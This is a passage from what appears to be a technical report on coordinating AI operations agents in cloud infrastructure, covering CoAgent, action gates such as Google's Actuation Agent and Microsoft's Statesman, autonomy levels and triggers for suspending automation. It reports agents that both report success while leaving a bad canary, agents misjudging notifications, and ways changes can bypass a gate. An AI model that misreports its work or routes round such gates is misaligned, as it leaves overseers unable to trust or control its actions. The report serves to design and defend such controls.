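Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is serializable if each agent can complete its task correctly when working alone, makes every change through a registered tool that declares its effects correctly, and responds correctly to notifications. Every dependency then runs from an earlier agent to a later one, so the agents' actions are consistent with a single order.

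### Preparing to undo a change

An agent often cannot work out how to reverse a change after making it, because the change may have destroyed the information needed to do so. CoAgent therefore requires each tool to have a registered inverse. The tool saves whatever the inverse will need before making the change, and keeps a separate script that can restore the earlier state. For example, a tool that deletes a database would first save a copy of its structure and contents. CoAgent discards the saved material when the agent's task is complete, so the inverse cannot undo a mistake that someone notices after that.

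Some actions, such as emailing a customer or making a payment, can't be reversed. CoAgent delays these until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this kind of delay on workflows that ended with an email and then failed or became outdated. A system that relied on reversing its actions afterwards sent 400 of the 500 emails it should have withheld. Atomix, which holds an email back until the rest of the work is settled, sent none of them and still delivered all 500 valid ones. When they deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 it should have withheld.

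Infrastructure changes can often be only partly undone. An agent can return traffic to a zone after a drain, but it cannot recover the purchases that failed in the meantime. It is even less clear what would undo a restart, since the program's earlier memory is gone. An agent should therefore not treat a change as safe just because its tool has an undo operation.

### The canary example

Lyu and colleagues use a test on a Kubernetes cluster to show how CoAgent differs from the older methods. A faulty update has left several programs running from a bad image (the packaged version of a program that Kubernetes runs). Agent A must find and repair all the affected programs. Agent B must prepare a canary for one of them, called geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of live traffic, and it should use the same image as the original.

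Without coordination, agent A lists the programs and finds three with the bad image. Agent B reads geo's image, which is still the bad one, and creates a canary from it. Agent A then repairs the three programs on its list, which it made before the canary existed. Its final check shows the canary, but agent A decides that the canary is outside the task. Both agents report success. The canary raises no alarm because it isn't running yet, and customers would first reach the bad image at the next release.

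If agent A had gone first, the canary would have copied a good image. If agent B had gone first, agent A would have found the canary and repaired it too. Neither order produces the actual outcome, so it is not serializable, even though the agents changed different programs. Separate leases on those programs would not have prevented it. A version check on each write would not have prevented it either, because geo's image had not yet changed when agent B copied it, and nobody else had touched the three programs that agent A repaired.

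| Method | Time | Canary's image | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Good | No overlap |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | Neither agent noticed the conflict |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good | Deadlock after about 16 s; agent B started again |
| Optimistic validation | 63.7 s | Good | Agent B discarded about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | Agent B corrected one setting |

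Under locking, each agent held a shared lock that blocked the other's next change. The software stopped agent B, which had to wait for agent A to finish before redoing its work. Agent B was idle for about 21 seconds in total. Validation let both agents finish, but agent B had looked through the whole cluster at the start, so each of agent A's three repairs conflicted with what agent B had read. Validation rejected agent B's work without identifying which part was wrong, so agent B repeated everything.

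With CoAgent, agent A repaired geo 15.7 seconds into the run, and CoAgent notified agent B of the new image. Agent B reread the image, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and replaced it, finishing 6.4 seconds after agent A's change. The run took one second longer than the uncoordinated one and used 20% more tokens (the units of text a model processes and companies pay for) than running the agents in turn.

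### Results from ten pairs of agents

The canary test was one of ten. Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records. The tasks in these benchmarks don't normally interfere with one another, so they wrote a conflicting task for a second agent to pair with each one. They ran every pair ten times under each method, or 100 trials per method. A trial counted as correct if the result met hand-written conditions for doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

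Without coordination, the agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as when they took turns, but only 13% of the trials were correct. The two older methods, locking and validation, were much more accurate but lost the gain in speed. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns. Validation caused 0.95 restarts per trial, ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns, and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

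CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Its accuracy was about five percentage points lower, because in 5 of the 100 trials an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make this mistake less often, which is plausible but untested.

Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. At 1.4 times the speed, CoAgent saves about 29% of the time the agents would need if they worked one at a time, or almost three minutes out of ten. An extra 5% risk of a wrong result cancels that saving once the average error causes about 57 minutes of outage. A bad canary that goes unnoticed until the next release could easily do more harm than that, while a server count that is slightly too high would do much less. The calculation applies only to agents whose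 tasks conflict, as they did in all of these trials.

Notifications could also be combined with a stricter check. The database could enforce the few conditions that must hold for an action to be safe, as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, and the model could judge the many other changes. The wording of notifications also deserves attention. CoAgent's notification in the canary test named the object and its new value. After a similar message, the smaller models tested by Zheng and colleagues still made an unsafe retry 26.6% of the time.

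### Limits of the evidence

The ten-pair experiment shows that CoAgent can resolve conflicts, but it doesn't measure how often operations agents conflict, because the researchers designed every pair to do so. Each AIOpsLab test ran two agents on a single-machine cluster, and all the agents used the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. In a major outage with twenty agents, a single change might trigger notifications to many of them, and each would need time to decide whether the change mattered.

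The fixed order could also delay urgent repairs. An agent that starts later may have the more urgent repair, but if it also comes later in the order, any irreversible action it needs must wait for the agents ahead of it. CoAgent's tests started both agents together, so they do not show how well CoAgent handles this situation.

The most demanding assumption is that every change passes through a registered tool. Conventional automation, or an engineer who types a command directly, can change the system without notifying any agent. For the same reason, CoAgent does not give its own agents an ordinary command line. When they need a new tool, a separate agent that can read the system but not change it builds one.

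Restricting agents to registered tools need not make them less capable. On 71 AIOpsLab tasks, an agent with this restriction solved 63, while one with an ordinary command line solved 45. The restricted agent also took 20% less time and cost 14% less. These runs used a stronger DeepSeek model and did not test agents against each other, so they provide no evidence about conflicts.

A registered tool's declared effects can still be wrong. When Mohammadi and colleagues made Atomix's declarations too narrow, leaving out some of the data that an action touched, 66 conflicting changes got through in 200 trials. Overly broad declarations are safer, but they make agents wait more often or, in CoAgent, would produce more notifications. CoAgent would not warn two agents draining different zones unless their tools declared the spare capacity that both drains depend on.

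## Checking each proposed change against total capacity and other changes

Suppose three clusters share a company's traffic. Each can carry 100 units, and the total load is 180. One agent wants to drain the north cluster because of a network fault, and it calculates that the other two clusters can carry the load because their combined capacity is 200. At the same moment, a second agent wants to drain the south cluster because of failing disks and reaches the same conclusion about the other two. Both drains go ahead, and the remaining cluster receives 180 units of traffic when it can carry only 100.

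Locks on individual clusters would not prevent this, because each agent changes a different cluster. Database engineers call the problem write skew. According to Jepsen's *A5B (Write Skew)*, it happens when two transactions write different objects and neither observes the other's write. It can break any rule that applies to the objects jointly, such as a limit on their sum. Here, the rule is that the clusters in service must be able to carry the load.

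*Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) illustrates write skew with two doctors, Alice and Bob, at least one of whom must be on call. Two transactions each check that both doctors are on call, then take a different one off. If the transactions run in turn, the second finds only one doctor on call and changes nothing. If they run at the same time, both see two doctors on call, and together they leave nobody on call.

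Two-phase locking and optimistic validation would both catch the conflict, because they account for what each transaction reads as well as what it writes. But when agents reason for minutes, locking would cause long waits and validation would cause repeated work. Ports and Grittner describe two narrower remedies. Programmers can declare the rule in the database, which then enforces it, or they can make every transaction that might break the rule update one shared record, so that concurrent transactions conflict on that record. An action gate can apply both remedies to infrastructure.

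### How a gate prevents the second drain

With an action gate, agents investigate and plan without holding locks, and they submit each change when it is ready. The gate handles requests one at a time. It approves a removal of capacity only if

measured capacity − capacity reserved for unfinished removals − capacity this request would remove ≥ current load.

After approving a request, the gate reserves the capacity before it considers the next one.

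| Request | Measured capacity | Already reserved | Left if approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain north | 300 | 0 | 200 | Approve and reserve 100 |
| Drain south, while north is still draining | 300 | 100 | 100 | Refuse |
| Drain south, after north has finished draining | 200 | 0 | 100 | Refuse |
| Drain south, after north is back in service | 300 | 0 | 200 | Approve and reserve 100 |

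The gate needs the reservation even if it handles requests in order. A drain can take minutes, and until it finishes, measurements may still show three clusters in service. A gate that checked only those measurements would approve the second drain too.

The gate also has to release each reservation as soon as the measurements reflect the change. If it releases the 100 units before the measurements show the drain, it can approve another change that leaves too little capacity. If it keeps the reservation afterwards, it subtracts the same cluster twice and refuses safe changes.

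Kubernetes has a small gate of this kind. The owner of a program can set a disruption budget, such as a rule that at least eight of its ten copies must stay available. Software that wants to remove a copy sends a request, and Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* describes two main outcomes, approval or refusal because of the budget. Kubernetes also keeps a list of removals it has approved but the program tracking the budget has not yet detected. It deletes an entry once that program detects that the copy is marked for deletion, or after a timeout in case the removal never happened. But a budget counts copies of a program within one cluster, so it would not have stopped the two drains.

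If the gate approves requests in the order they arrive, a drain for routine maintenance can block a later, more urgent drain for failing disks. The gate could instead let an urgent request cancel a reservation for work that has not started. It should also give the reason for any refusal, because the agent may have other ways to reduce the harm, such as moving only the programs that use the failing disks.

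A gate also saves engineers from examining every combination of changes in advance. If agents can make 30 kinds of change, there are 465 possible pairs, counting two changes of the same kind. Ports and Grittner describe the equivalent problem at the Wisconsin court system, where more than 20 full-time programmers were writing new queries for a database with hundreds of tables, and it was not feasible to maintain an up-to-date analysis of how the queries interacted. With a gate, engineers only have to list the conditions that must hold after every change, although writing that list is difficult too.

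### Google's Actuation Agent

In the system that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, AI Operator cannot run its own scripts on Google's infrastructure and must go through a gate called Actus, or the Actuation Agent. The paper presents the gate's safety checks as deterministic, despite the name "Agent", so the same request in the same conditions should get the same answer.

The gate first filters a list of permitted tools, such as those for draining traffic or adding capacity, for each situation. To drain a cluster, an agent picks the tool and submits a request. The gate fills in the missing details and turns the request into a specific plan that software can check, so a vague intention such as "move traffic away from the fault" has to become a named operation on a named cluster before anything happens.

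The gate then runs its checks. A dry run predicts the plan's outcome and how much of the system it would affect, without changing anything. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs. The gate also verifies that the action targets an open incident, which should stop an agent from changing a service that nobody has reported as faulty, and checks for other actions in progress.

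Google adds a capacity check and rate limits for drains. The capacity check should block the second drain in the three-cluster example. Rate limits guard against an agent repeating a change that is harmless when done once. For example, an agent caught in a loop might restart a service every two minutes, and each restart could pass the capacity check. Google uses a global limit as well as limits for individual agents.

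After the change begins, the gate records the operation and repeatedly checks the infrastructure to see whether the change succeeded. It also gives engineers an emergency stop.

The paper leaves out several details that matter for write skew. It does not specify whether the check for other actions covers only changes to the same cluster or also changes elsewhere that use the same spare capacity, or whether the gate reserves capacity for unfinished drains. The check for an open incident also has a gap, because if triage has opened separate incidents for the login and payment problems, both agents can cite an open incident when they ask to restart the same database.

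*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes similar checks on an AI assistant that Google's engineers use. The assistant chooses from a fixed set of tools, each labelled with its risk, for example as reversible or destructive. A separate layer applies rules that depend on the situation, such as banning global restarts at peak traffic or requiring two people to approve. Such a rule could also block a rollback while the service is receiving new configuration, because rolling back then may be unsafe.

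### Autonomy levels and human approval

Google grades its operations agents by how much they may do without a person.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the change | Who carries it out | Who handles unfamiliar incidents that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1 | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2 | Software | Person | Software | Person |
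| L3 | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4 | Software | Software | Software | Software |

L3 applies only to specific, well-defined situations. AI Operator currently works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move from L2 to L3, an agent must succeed consistently on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right mitigation. Its answers must match the exact details, such as which version of which program to restore.

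Even after an agent has earned a permission level, the gate can apply a lower one to a particular request. Suppose an agent with L3 permission asks to drain a cluster. If the gate detects a raised risk score or an abnormal infrastructure state, it downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.

In a major outage, when the infrastructure is abnormal almost everywhere, this rule might cause the gate to send most requests to engineers who are already busy. If agents submitted 30 requests in ten minutes and each took two minutes to review, the reviews would take an hour of engineers' time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that engineers who review large amounts of AI-written code get tired and start approving it without proper scrutiny. Engineers reviewing many mitigations could do something similar.

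Waiting for an engineer's approval also complicates reservations. If the gate does not reserve capacity during the wait, it must repeat the check afterwards. If it does, one unanswered request can block every other drain. A reasonable compromise would be a reservation that expires after a few minutes, followed by a fresh check.

According to the paper, a failed safety check can also be the reason for an L2 request, so an engineer may be able to approve a change that the gate would not have let an agent make alone. That is useful when the check is wrong, but dangerous if the engineer doesn't know about the first drain. Google says its underlying tools should be unable to take down production no matter who uses them, which suggests that some limits apply to engineers too, but it does not list those limits.

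In the paper, Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but it does not publish how many harmful changes the gate approved or how many safe ones it refused. A company would need both figures to judge such a gate, because a gate that refused every change would never approve a harmful one.

### Statesman separates what is from what should be

*A Network-State Management Service* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2014) describes Statesman, a system Microsoft built to check changes proposed by conventional automation. At the time, Statesman managed the networks of ten Azure data centres. It kept about 1.5 million values up to date, such as whether a link was on and which software a switch was running.

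The paper gives its own example of write skew. Two switches connect a group of server racks to the rest of a data centre. One program tries to shut down switch A because the switch is corrupting data, while another tries to restart switch B to upgrade its software. Each change is safe only if the other switch stays up, so making both at once would cut off the racks.

Statesman prevents this by keeping three descriptions of the network. The observed state is what monitoring last found. A proposed state contains the changes one program requests. The target state combines the proposals Statesman has accepted, and only Statesman may change the network to match it.

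When a proposal arrives, Statesman first checks whether the change is still possible, because a link may have failed since the program read the observed state. It then looks for conflicts with the target state. Finally, it works out what the network would look like with the proposal added and tests the result against its safety conditions. The target state acts like a reservation, so if switch B's restart is already in it, Statesman rejects the proposal to shut down switch A, even if switch B is still running.

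Statesman had two safety conditions. Every rack had to stay physically connected to the others in its data centre and to the outside, and 99% of rack pairs had to keep at least half their normal capacity.

In one data centre, an upgrade program was working through ten groups of racks, each connected through four switches. Under the capacity condition, Statesman let it take down two switches at a time. A second program then shut off a faulty link between one rack in the fourth group and switch 1. When the upgrade reached that group, Statesman allowed switches 1 and 2 to go down together, because the rack had already lost its link to switch 1. It then allowed switches 3 and 4 to go down only one at a time. A fixed limit of two switches would have allowed 3 and 4 to go down together, leaving that rack with a quarter of its usual capacity. The upgrade program slowed down even though it had no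 information about the faulty link or the program that had shut it off.

If two programs propose changes to the same value, Statesman can accept the newer proposal or use locks with two priority levels. In a test on the links between data centres, the upgrade program took a high-priority lock on a router. The program that directs traffic could not then get its usual low-priority lock, so it moved traffic elsewhere. The upgrade program waited until the router carried no traffic, upgraded it and released the lock. Operators had previously arranged such work by hand.

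Sun and colleagues considered two alternatives. The first was one large program that did everything, but it would be very complex and would grow with every new need. The second was to have the programs coordinate directly, but each would then have to understand the others' plans, and engineers would have to retest them all whenever one changed. The same argument applies to operations agents, particularly those from different vendors.

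The checks take little time. One round took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds in most data centres, and 99% of rounds took no more than 11.2 seconds in the most complex one. For an agent that has already spent four minutes on a diagnosis, 11.2 seconds adds about 5%. In a test where a program shut down a faulty link, the check took 0.28% of the total time, while running the commands on the switch took 58%.

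Statesman can reject part of a proposal and accept the rest, which suits agents less well. Sun and colleagues chose this so that one unavailable switch would not hold up a large upgrade. They had seen no harm from it but planned to let programs mark changes that belong together. An agent's mitigation may well contain such changes. For example, if an agent gives two services a new password for talking to each other and the gate accepts the change for only one of them, the connection breaks.

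Letting the newer proposal win is also risky. It worked at Microsoft because two programs rarely wanted to change the same value. But it would not end the loop described earlier between a performance agent and a cost agent, because each new proposal would replace the last. Like Google's paper, the Statesman paper does not report how many dangerous proposals the system stopped or how many safe ones it refused.

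### Outdated data and missing conditions

A gate can approve an unsafe change if its data is out of date. Suppose that the load in the three-cluster example has risen from 180 to 210 since the last measurement. The gate still uses the old figure, so it approves draining one cluster, and the remaining two are overloaded. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the recorded status of a disruption budget may lag behind the actual state of the system.

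A safety margin helps, but it can also block repairs. If the gate requires 10% more capacity than the measured load of 180 units, the minimum is 198 units and the gate still allows one drain. With a 20% margin, the minimum is 216 units and the gate blocks every drain, including one that would move customers away from a broken cluster.

The gate can also use fresher data for decisions that need it. Statesman let programs read either current values or saved copies up to five minutes old. The saved copies were adequate for planning an upgrade that would take hours, but not for reacting to a failed link. Statesman also rechecked its target state in every round, and held back changes it had already accepted if they would now break a condition because the network had changed.

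Monitoring may be wrong during a major outage. During the AWS outage, health checks failed for load balancers that were working. A gate that relied on those checks would have counted too little capacity and refused more drains, which is the safer mistake. If the gate instead counted a dead cluster as healthy because its last report was good, it could approve a drain that leaves customers without service. The gate should therefore stop counting a cluster's capacity when its reports stop arriving.

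Even with perfect data, a gate checks only the conditions that someone has written down. If there is enough spare capacity around the north cluster, a capacity check will allow the drain even if the cluster holds the only current copy of a database. Statesman's connectivity condition covered the physical links but not the rules that direct traffic over them, so it could pass a network in which two racks were connected but could not communicate. Microsoft left out those rules because programs sometimes separate customers' traffic on purpose.

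Adding conditions can make some kinds of change impossible. For example, a company might require that the service survive the loss of one more cluster after any drain. With a load of 180 and three clusters that can each handle 100, that condition would rule out all drains. Sun and colleagues give a similar example, in which a rule that all switches must be working would make it impossible to upgrade any of them.

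A gate also checks only whether a change is safe, so it can approve one that won't help. In the simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, the engineer approved the restart the assistant recommended, but it failed because the fault was in a recent configuration change. Similarly, a gate can approve a second restart of a database after the first has finished, if the database is healthy enough for the restart to look safe. Preventing the duplicate would require another rule, such as a waiting period after each restart.

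### Changes that bypass the gate

A gate cannot reserve capacity for a change it never receives. If older automation shuts down a third of the south cluster to save money while the gate is approving a drain of the north cluster, about 167 units of capacity remain for a load of 180. The gate will detect the shortfall only when new measurements arrive.

Kubernetes has this weakness because deleting copies of a program directly bypasses the budget check. The Kubernetes project therefore tells operators to use tools that request removals through the gate. *KEP-4563*, a proposal for a new way to request removals, states that the current gate and its budgets have many problems, including some that affect program availability and data safety.

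People bypass gates too, often for good reasons. In one case at Microsoft, operators took a switch out of service, reset it to its original software and put it back. Statesman detected that the switch no longer matched the target state and upgraded it again, without any request from the upgrade program. This did no harm and saved someone a task. But if the operators had restored the old software because the new version was faulty, Statesman would have reinstalled the faulty version. An engineer who bypasses such a gate therefore also has to update its target state.

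The most reliable protection is to remove the permissions that make it possible to bypass the gate. Google gives its agents their own identities and no standing access to production, so they can obtain permissions only when they need them. It also applies the same drain checks to people and agents. Older automation is harder to control because someone has to find each program and change how it works. Until then, a company can at least have the gate read these programs' logs, so that it detects their changes sooner than it would from measurements.

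### When the gate itself fails

If every change has to pass through the gate, a broken gate can block every repair. The company must decide beforehand whether agents may make changes while the gate is down.

If the program that tracks a disruption budget hits an error and cannot calculate how many removals are safe, Kubernetes allows none. This prevents a removal from taking down the last working copy while the safe number is unknown, but it also prevents an agent that goes through this check from moving programs off a failing machine.

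Suppose the gate is down for half an hour, and in that time agents propose ten mitigations that would each shorten an incident by five minutes. Refusing them all adds 50 minutes of incident time. Now suppose one proposed change in 50 is a harmful one that the gate would normally stop, and that such a change causes a four-hour outage. Allowing all ten then adds an expected 48 minutes of outage, so the two policies are about equally bad. If agents are working on a major outage and one change in ten is harmful, the expected outage from allowing them rises to 240 minutes. These figures are invented, and delays also do more harm when more customers are affected. But they suggest that allowing everything is most dangerous when many agents are active at once.

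The gate is also most likely to fail then if it depends on the same systems as everything else, as EC2's leases did in the AWS outage. A gate should store its reservations independently of the services it protects. Statesman kept separate storage in each data centre, partly so that a broken connection between data centres would not disable it.

Running several copies of the gate makes a complete failure less likely, but it can bring back write skew. One copy could approve the north drain while another approves the south drain, before either has received the other's reservation. The copies have to share one record of reservations and check its version each time they update it. The record must also survive a restart, or the reservations for drains still in progress will be lost.

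Refused requests can also overload a gate. Red Hat's *4.1.4 cluster creating 400+ eviction requests a second* (2019) records five Kubernetes clusters that were each refusing more than 300 removals a second. An engineer guessed that someone had removed many machines at once and that there was nowhere to put the programs running on them. The software tried again five seconds after each refusal, so 300 refusals a second would mean about 1,500 programs were waiting to move. Lengthening the pause after each refusal would reduce this load, as would telling the agent what has to change before its request can succeed.

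While the gate is down, a company could refuse agents' requests to drain, restart or delete anything but allow a short list of changes that add capacity. It should choose even that list carefully, because new servers may open more connections to an already overloaded database. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE: Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* lists well-defined backup options, either automated or manual, among Google's requirements for its agents, and a gate needs them just as much. Engineers should have their own route for urgent changes, with its own record of what they did, and they need to practise using it before an emergency.

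## Deciding when an outage is large enough to suspend automation

When one machine in a large fleet stops responding, starting its programs on another is usually the right repair. This works only if the machine has really failed and another has room for them. In a major outage neither may be true, and automation that keeps applying the same rule can make the damage worse.

### Why a rule for isolated faults fails

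Suppose a company has 200 machines and each has a 1% chance of being down at any moment, independently of the others. On average, two are down. The chance that ten or more are down by coincidence is about 1 in 25,000, so ten simultaneous failures almost certainly have a common cause, such as a power failure, a bad update or a broken network link between the machines and the monitoring software. If the link is broken, the machines may still be serving customers and need no repair. Machines brought in to replace those that failed after a bad update may receive the same update.

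Capacity is the other problem. If all 200 machines are 60% busy, their work would fill 120 machines completely. When 20 machines fail, the remaining 180 can take over and will be 67% busy. When 120 fail, the remaining 80 would need to run at 150% of their capacity. If a share f of the machines fails and each machine was using a share u of its capacity, the others can take over all the work only if

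u ≤ 1 − f.

If machines are 60% busy, losing 40% of them leaves the rest fully loaded. Moving more work onto the healthy machines after that overloads them. Adding machines would help, but a major outage can also prevent new ones from starting, as it did for Redshift in October 2025.

A suspension prevents this harm but leaves real faults unrepaired, so a company has to decide in advance what will trigger one.

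### A declared severity level

The simplest trigger is a person's decision. Many companies grade incidents by severity, and a company can suspend some or all automated changes when an incident receives the highest grade. At Google, engineers decide when to press a "Red Button" meant for what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call catastrophic, complex outages. Their paper gives no numeric threshold for pressing it.

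People can take account of evidence that monitoring misses, such as a call from a large customer. But they can't declare an outage until someone has read the alerts and understood how far the damage extends. In the AWS outage, engineers took almost three hours to suspend automatic failover. Even if a declaration took only 15 minutes, ten agents that each make a change every five minutes would make 30 changes before it.

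Severity measures harm to customers, which can be high even when automation is safe. If an expired certificate blocks all payments, the incident may deserve the highest grade even though nearly every machine is healthy. Suspending all automation would then stop useful repairs elsewhere. Engineers who expect a suspension may also hesitate to declare a severe incident.

### The share of machines that are unhealthy

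Software can act sooner by comparing the number of unhealthy machines with the size of the fleet. A well-documented example is the node controller in Kubernetes, where "node" means a machine. The values below are the defaults in version 1.36, which version 1.37 has since replaced.

Nodes send regular signals, called heartbeats, and the controller checks each node's state every five seconds. According to Kubernetes' *kube controller manager*, a running node may be silent for 50 seconds before the controller marks it unhealthy. The controller waits another five minutes before it begins to evict the node's programs, removing them so that they can start on other nodes.

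Kubernetes' *Nodes* gives the normal eviction rate as one node every ten seconds. If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone with more than 50 nodes are unhealthy, the controller reduces the rate to one node every 100 seconds.

In a zone of 200 nodes, 120 unhealthy ones make up 60%, so the reduced rate applies. The difference is large:

- At the normal rate, evicting them takes 120 / 0.1 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.
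- At the reduced rate, it takes 120 / 0.01 = 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes.

The slower rate gives engineers time to find out whether the nodes have really failed. If the cause is a broken network link that engineers repair 30 minutes after the first eviction, the controller will have emptied about 18 nodes at the slower rate, compared with all 120 at the normal rate. But if the nodes really have failed, some programs will wait more than three hours for a new place to run.

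Evictions slow sharply when the unhealthy share reaches 55%. With 109 of 200 nodes unhealthy, they take about 18 minutes. One more failure brings the share to exactly 55%, and they take just over three hours.

The trigger comes later when nodes fail gradually than when they fail together. If 120 nodes stop reporting at once, the controller marks them unhealthy within about a minute, long before the first eviction. If one node fails every ten seconds, the controller starts evicting programs from the first node after about six minutes and marks the 110th node unhealthy after 19 minutes. By then it has emptied about 80 nodes.

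A 55% threshold may also be too high for a busy zone. Unless other zones have room, the capacity formula shows that the healthy 45% of nodes can absorb the work of the other 55% only if all the nodes were at most 45% busy before the outage. Huawei Cloud, which runs Kubernetes for its customers, warns in *Unhealthy AZ Threshold* that a higher threshold can lead to large-scale migration and overloaded clusters. Its *Node Eviction Rate* adds that if the controller evicts too many programs, they may have nowhere to start, which slows recovery.

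Planned maintenance can trigger a suspension by mistake. Suppose engineers have switched off 8 of the 20 nodes in a zone, and 3 of the other 12 fail. Then 55% of the zone's nodes count as unhealthy, although only a quarter of the nodes in use have failed. Kubernetes (2026) describes a similar problem in the software that installs a program on every node, which cannot distinguish a failed update from deliberate maintenance. Version 1.37 adds a standard way to mark a node as under maintenance, but Kubernetes describes its use by other components as later work.

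### Small clusters and silent zones

In a zone of 50 nodes or fewer, the controller stops evictions once 55% of the nodes are unhealthy. If 27 nodes fail in a 50-node zone, the zone is below the threshold and evictions take four and a half minutes, but if 28 fail, evictions stop. In a 51-node zone, 29 failures exceed the threshold, and evictions continue at the slow rate for about 48 minutes. The threshold applies only when at least three nodes are unhealthy, so two failures in a three-node zone do not change the eviction rate.

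The rule changes again when every node in a zone is unhealthy. Companies spread their nodes over several zones so that work can move if a whole zone fails. If other zones are healthy, the controller evicts work at the normal rate, which takes about 33 minutes in a 200-node zone. If one node in the zone is still healthy, the reduced rate applies, and evicting work from the other 199 takes more than five and a half hours, about ten times as long.

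A zone that stops reporting may have lost only its connection to the controller. Its programs may still be running when the controller orders replacements elsewhere. The 55% rule does not protect against this because the normal rate applies.

When every node in every zone is unhealthy, the controller treats its own connection as the problem and evicts nothing. This safeguard is fragile because, according to Kubernetes, if some nodes reappear, the controller does evict programs from those that are still unhealthy. If three zones of 200 nodes all go silent and one node in the north zone then reports again, the documented rules allow evictions to resume at the reduced rate in the north zone and at the normal rate in the two silent zones. One node's report is weak evidence that the connection to the other 599 works.

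### Cluster API and Envoy

Cluster API, a tool that creates and replaces machines for Kubernetes, lets a company set its own limit with a field called maxUnhealthy. In an example in Cluster API's *Configure a MachineHealthCheck*, the limit is 40% of 25 machines, so the tool replaces up to ten unhealthy machines but replaces none if 11 are unhealthy. With the same percentage and the 200 machines above, it would stop once more than 80 were unhealthy. Alauda's *MachineHealthCheck [cluster.x-k8s.io/v1beta1]* marks the field as deprecated and due for removal in the next version of the interface, so companies that rely on it should check what replaces it.

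Stopping automation completely can leave it stuck. If 11 of the 25 machines have really failed, the count stays at 11 and Cluster API never resumes on its own. Once an engineer repairs one machine by hand, Cluster API can replace the other ten. Kubernetes avoids this problem in large zones by slowing evictions, so some work always continues.

Envoy, a program that distributes requests among servers, normally sends them only to available servers. Envoy's *Panic threshold* explains that when fewer than 50% are available, Envoy suspends this rule and sends requests either to all servers or to none.

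Suppose ten servers can each handle 200 requests a second and together receive 1,000. If six fail their health checks and all requests go to the other four, those four receive 250 each and might fail too. If Envoy spreads the requests over all ten, each receives 100. All 1,000 requests then succeed if the health checks were wrong, and about 400 succeed if the six servers really are down. Envoy's documentation recommends sending no requests if a service tends to fail completely, because this quickly relieves the servers, but advises against this if the service can still answer some requests when degraded.

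Unlike the 55% rule, Envoy's threshold accounts for spare capacity elsewhere. If only 25% of the main servers but all of the backup servers are healthy, Envoy sends 65% of the traffic to the backup and does not apply the threshold. If both groups are 25% healthy, it applies the threshold to both.

A health check designed for another purpose can trigger this threshold. Lazovskiy (2023), in *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*, described a database with one main server and several standby servers. He wanted Envoy to use only the main server, so the standby servers failed their health checks even when nothing was broken. Envoy kept sending them requests anyway. Stephan Zuercher replied that the 50% threshold was probably responsible and recommended disabling it by setting it to zero.

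### The number of linked incidents

Counting linked incidents can reveal an outage even when most machines are healthy. DynamoDB's failure in October 2025 began in its DNS records, so a count of unhealthy servers might not have shown it at first, but errors appeared in many services that depended on DynamoDB.

The count can rise only as fast as alerts arrive, so if most alert rules wait five minutes before they fire, the trigger takes at least that long, plus the time triage takes to link the incidents. A company that counts linked alerts could also suspend automation because of noise, since about 30% of the alerts in the Huawei storm described earlier repeated one minor warning. Counting affected services avoids that problem.

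Triage errors can stop automation unnecessarily or let it continue during a large outage. Suppose a company suspends automation when a group of linked incidents affects at least ten services. If triage wrongly merges two unrelated incidents, one affecting seven services and the other affecting five different ones, the group reaches 12 and automation stops. If it splits a real outage of 12 services into three groups of four, automation continues. A second threshold for the total number of affected services, linked or not, would catch the split outage, but it has to be high enough that the incidents open on an ordinary day don't trigger it. Neither threshold appears to have a widely documented default, so a company would have to set both from its own records.

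### An unusual rate of automated changes

The triggers described so far detect signs of an outage. Counting automated changes can reveal a problem with the response itself, such as an agent that keeps restarting a service or twenty agents that all react to one fault. This method doesn't rely on health checks. An action gate can count changes as it approves them, so the count can rise within seconds, but it leaves out changes that bypass the gate. A single harmful change also won't raise the count enough to trigger a suspension.

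A threshold on the number of recent changes can suspend automation when nothing is wrong. A company may replace hundreds of servers during a planned upgrade, or add many when traffic rises in the morning. Chance also causes false triggers. If agents make an average of four changes every ten minutes, at random and independently, they would reach a threshold of 12 changes in ten minutes about once every eight days, and a threshold of 15 about once a year. Real changes come in bursts, so agents would reach both thresholds more often than that.

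A company also has to choose between limiting the rate of changes and limiting how many are under way. A rate limit slows the damage but does not cap the total. At its normal rate, the Kubernetes node controller could empty 360 nodes in an hour. Cluster API has a stricter rule for the machines that run a cluster's management software, and does not start replacing one until the previous replacement is complete. Limiting the number under way contains a mistake better, but it also slows recovery when several machines have really failed.

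For operations agents, Papapanagiotou and colleagues also call for automated circuit breakers, which cut off an agent stuck in a loop or using too many resources. Limits on individual agents are not enough in a major outage. If 20 agents may each make three changes in ten minutes, they can make 60 in total without any exceeding its limit. Google's global rate limits address this for traffic drains.

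### Repeated failed mitigations

If several mitigations in a row fail, the diagnosis may be wrong, or the fault may lie in something every mitigation depends on, such as a cloud provider that has run out of machines. Suspending automation after repeated failures requires no estimate of the outage's size, but it can only be done once those failures have happened.

Cluster API can limit repeated replacements of the machines that run a cluster's management software. An example in its documentation allows up to five retries. If every new machine fails to start and Cluster API waits its default ten minutes before giving up on each one, the first replacement and five retries take about an hour. By default, Cluster API has no limit and retries forever without a pause.

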